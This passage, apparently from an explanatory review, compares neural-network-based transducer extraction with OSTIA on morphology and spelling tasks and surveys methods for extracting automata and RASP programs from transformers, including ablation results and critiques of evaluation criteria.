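Extraction beat both versions of OSTIA on 21 of 22 data sets for inflection, all 15 for spelling-to-sound conversion, and four of seven for old spellings. Its average accuracy on inflection was 76%, compared with 16% for OSTIA and 90% for the experts. On spelling-to-sound conversion, extraction averaged 33% and OSTIA 6%.

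On old spellings the gap was much smaller, 51% to 44%, and leaving every word unchanged would score 37%. Ginn and colleagues don't explain why OSTIA did better on German, Portuguese and Icelandic. If many test words also occurred in training, OSTIA would have an advantage, because it reproduces every pair it was trained on.

The one-day limit doesn't explain OSTIA's low scores. Plain OSTIA reached the limit only on German, where it still won. DD-OSTIA reached it on ten of the 44 data sets.

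The tests were very small for some of the languages where the extracted transducer came closest to the expert's. For Tajik, each transducer got 15 of 16 words right. Cebuano is better evidence because its test had 111 words, and each transducer got 96 right.

The extracted Cebuano transducer, though, has 280 states, compared with 30 in the expert's. Minimization removes only some of the excess. It treats each input letter and its output as a single symbol, so it can't merge states that differ only in when they write their output. We saw the same problem with the four-state machine for the final-d rule, where no two rows matched until we moved the output.

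### Outputs that come too early

The method has trouble when the correct output depends on later letters. In English, c sounds like k in *cat* and like s in *cent*. The alignment pairs c with k in one word and with s in the other, but the network has to output k or s before it reads the next letter.

The final-d rule would cause the same failure. Its outputs are as long as its inputs, and the algorithm always pairs letters one to one when the lengths match. It therefore pairs the input d with the output t in the word d, but with the output d in the word dn. The network reads the d from its initial state in both words, so the two cases share one hidden state and no boundary can separate them.

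One-to-one pairing can also be wrong when a single sound takes two symbols. The word *rite* has four letters, and its pronunciation has four symbols, two of them for the vowel. The algorithm therefore pairs the letter t with the second half of the vowel and the silent e with the sound t.

A subsequential transducer can handle *cat* and *cent* by delaying its output for c until it reads the next letter. Ginn and colleagues suggest a different alignment, in which c gets an empty output and the next letter gets both sounds. The final-d rule would also need an end marker, so that the transducer can write the t after the last letter. Output that comes too early cannot be corrected here because no later step pushes it back, whereas the problem in Gildea and Jurafsky's aligned version of OSTIA was output that came too late.

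A better alignment is not enough when the delay has no limit, as with the function that turns a^n b into b^n and a^n c into c^n. For these cases, Ginn and colleagues suggest learning a bimachine, which reads the word from both ends and determines each output from both states. Inflection suffers less from this problem because the grammatical tags, which specify the form to produce, come before the word.

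### How much the network contributes

Extraction differs from OSTIA in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the network. Ginn and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on four data sets:

| Version | Zapotec inflection | Kongo inflection | Georgian sounds | Swedish old spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.6% | 84.6% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
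| Simpler alignment | 64.6% | 87.8% | 40.7% | 53.9% |
| No artificial inputs | 64.3% | 81.4% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| Network predicts the next letter pair | 63.6% | 84.0% | 51.1% | 57.9% |
| Network judges whether a pair is correct | 58.0% | 85.9% | 56.0% | 54.9% |

The alignment mattered most for Georgian. The simpler method looks for the fewest edits that turn the input into the output, which helps little when letters and sounds share no symbols. Artificial inputs helped on three data sets, by up to 8 points. The choice of training task had no consistent effect, although Ginn and colleagues had expected it to matter. Small differences mean little here, since 3 points on the Kongo data are only five words. The full method's Swedish score is also uncertain, because their main comparison lists it as 57.9%.

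None of these tests removes the network. Gildea and Jurafsky found that alignment alone greatly improved OSTIA on English flapping, so the natural control would be to run OSTIA on the same aligned pairs. A second control would be to have a network label many artificial inputs and run OSTIA on the enlarged sample. Ginn and colleagues discuss this control but expect it to produce very large machines. If OSTIA trained this way were as accurate as extraction, the benefit would come from the network's predictions, and grouping its hidden states would add little.

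Even so, the weakest version for Georgian got 40.7% right, far above OSTIA's 1.3%. Alignment quality and artificial inputs therefore can't explain the whole difference, unless even a crude alignment would greatly improve OSTIA's accuracy.

### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no running state to cluster, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and extracted an automaton from that network. When the transformer had learned a language perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on every word. The transformer did no better than guessing at recognizing binary numbers divisible by 3. The automaton extracted for that task agreed with the transformer on 69% of words and had about 30 states, although three are enough.

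L* tends to return large machines for any network that has not generalized, as Weiss and colleagues had found with recurrent networks. Zhang and colleagues take the large automata extracted from transformers as a sign that the transformers memorized sequences, but the size shows that L* found no small machine that fits, which could have causes other than memorization.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that such an automaton describes the imitation, not the transformer. They extract an automaton directly from the transformer, treating the numbers just before its output layer as its state. The result is a Moore machine, which attaches outputs to states instead of transitions. They trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100.

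An extracted machine needs separate tests because it can compute a function that the network has not learned. Adriaensen and Maene extracted the exact parity machine in two of three runs, although the parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Near the end of long strings, the transformers were right only 46% of the time. The extraction missed these mistakes because its search for counterexamples starts with short strings, on which the transformers were right.

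In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene used extraction to explain a failure. They trained transformers only on strings in the target language, such as the language of strings made up only of 1s, and the transformers did very badly on strings outside it. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly and lacked the state that rejects a string once it contains a 0. OSTIA made a similar mistake when it merged N into START, because no correct pair could show that words containing nt have no output.

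Extracted transitions may be accurate even when training did not produce them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states and clustered their internal activity. The error score measured how far the recovered transition probabilities were from the true ones, with 0 being perfect. When each symbol was a strong clue to the state, trained transformers scored 0.114 and untrained ones 0.120, while randomly shuffled states scored 0.379. Even with random weights, a transformer's activity reflected the hidden states closely enough to give nearly the same transitions. With weaker clues, training clearly reduced the error, from 0.271 to 0.221, and with very weak clues the method recovered nothing.

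The study also copied internal activity from one sequence into another. With strong and moderate clues, this changed the predictions much more when the two sequences were in different recovered states than when they were in the same one. This is better evidence than the arrows alone because it shows that the model's output depends on the difference between the states.

A short program may describe a transformer better than a table of states. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a trained transformer as a program in a language related to C-RASP and then delete every part that has little effect on the program's output. One program, which finds the most common letter in a string, shrank from more than 16 million lines to three. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program compares the numbers of opening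 and closing brackets instead of listing states.

The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the transformers generalized to longer inputs, and on nine of 14 formal languages. It failed on all six tasks and languages where the transformers did not generalize. Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it matches the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. A successful program can differ from its transformer on up to one in ten of these inputs, and the criterion doesn't limit how often they differ on longer ones.
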